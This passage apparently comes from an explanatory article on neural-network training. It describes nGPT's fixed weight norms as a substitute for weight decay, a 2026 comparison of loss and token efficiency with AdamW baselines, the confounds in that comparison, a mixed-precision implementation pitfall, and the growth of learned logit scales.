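where the learned factor α, which can differ by coordinate, determines how far the stream moves towards the block's output. The stream therefore cannot keep growing with depth or training time. nGPT uses no weight decay and removes the usual normalization layers.

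Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, compared nGPT mixture-of-experts models with 1 to 30 billion parameters to unnormalized models trained using AdamW and λ = 0.1. The nGPT models had lower validation loss, at 1.588 versus 1.644 for the smallest model and 1.175 versus 1.211 for the largest. The 30-billion-parameter nGPT model, which uses 3.2 billion parameters per token, matched its counterpart's final loss with about half of the trillion training tokens. Each step took about 6% longer.

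This is the largest comparison of a fixed norm with decay in training language models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the norm, because nGPT also had a different architecture, learning-rate schedule and version of Adam. One change to Adam, which allows larger updates where gradients are tiny, by itself saved 15–20% of the tokens in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The baseline used recommended settings, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg did not have enough computation to test every component separately. The results show that a large model can train well without decay, but not that removing decay halves the required data.

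Loshchilov and Ginsburg warn that programmers implementing a fixed norm in mixed precision often normalize the weights the model computes with but forget to normalize the copy that the optimizer updates. The next step then starts from weights with the wrong norm.

Fixing the norms also shifts some growth to the parameters that remain free. Because nGPT's final vectors and output embeddings have a fixed length, their dot products are bounded, so the model needs a learned scale for each token's logit to make confident predictions. In an earlier 8-billion-parameter nGPT model trained on 4 trillion tokens, the average of these scales kept growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The scales grow because larger logits still reduce the cross-entropy loss.

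The growing scale also enlarges the gradients passed back to the rest of the network. Loshchilov and Ginsburg cancel the average scale during backpropagation but leave the logits unchanged. A fixed weight norm can therefore replace weight decay in the matrices, but developers must still monitor the scales and outputs that the norm does not constrain.
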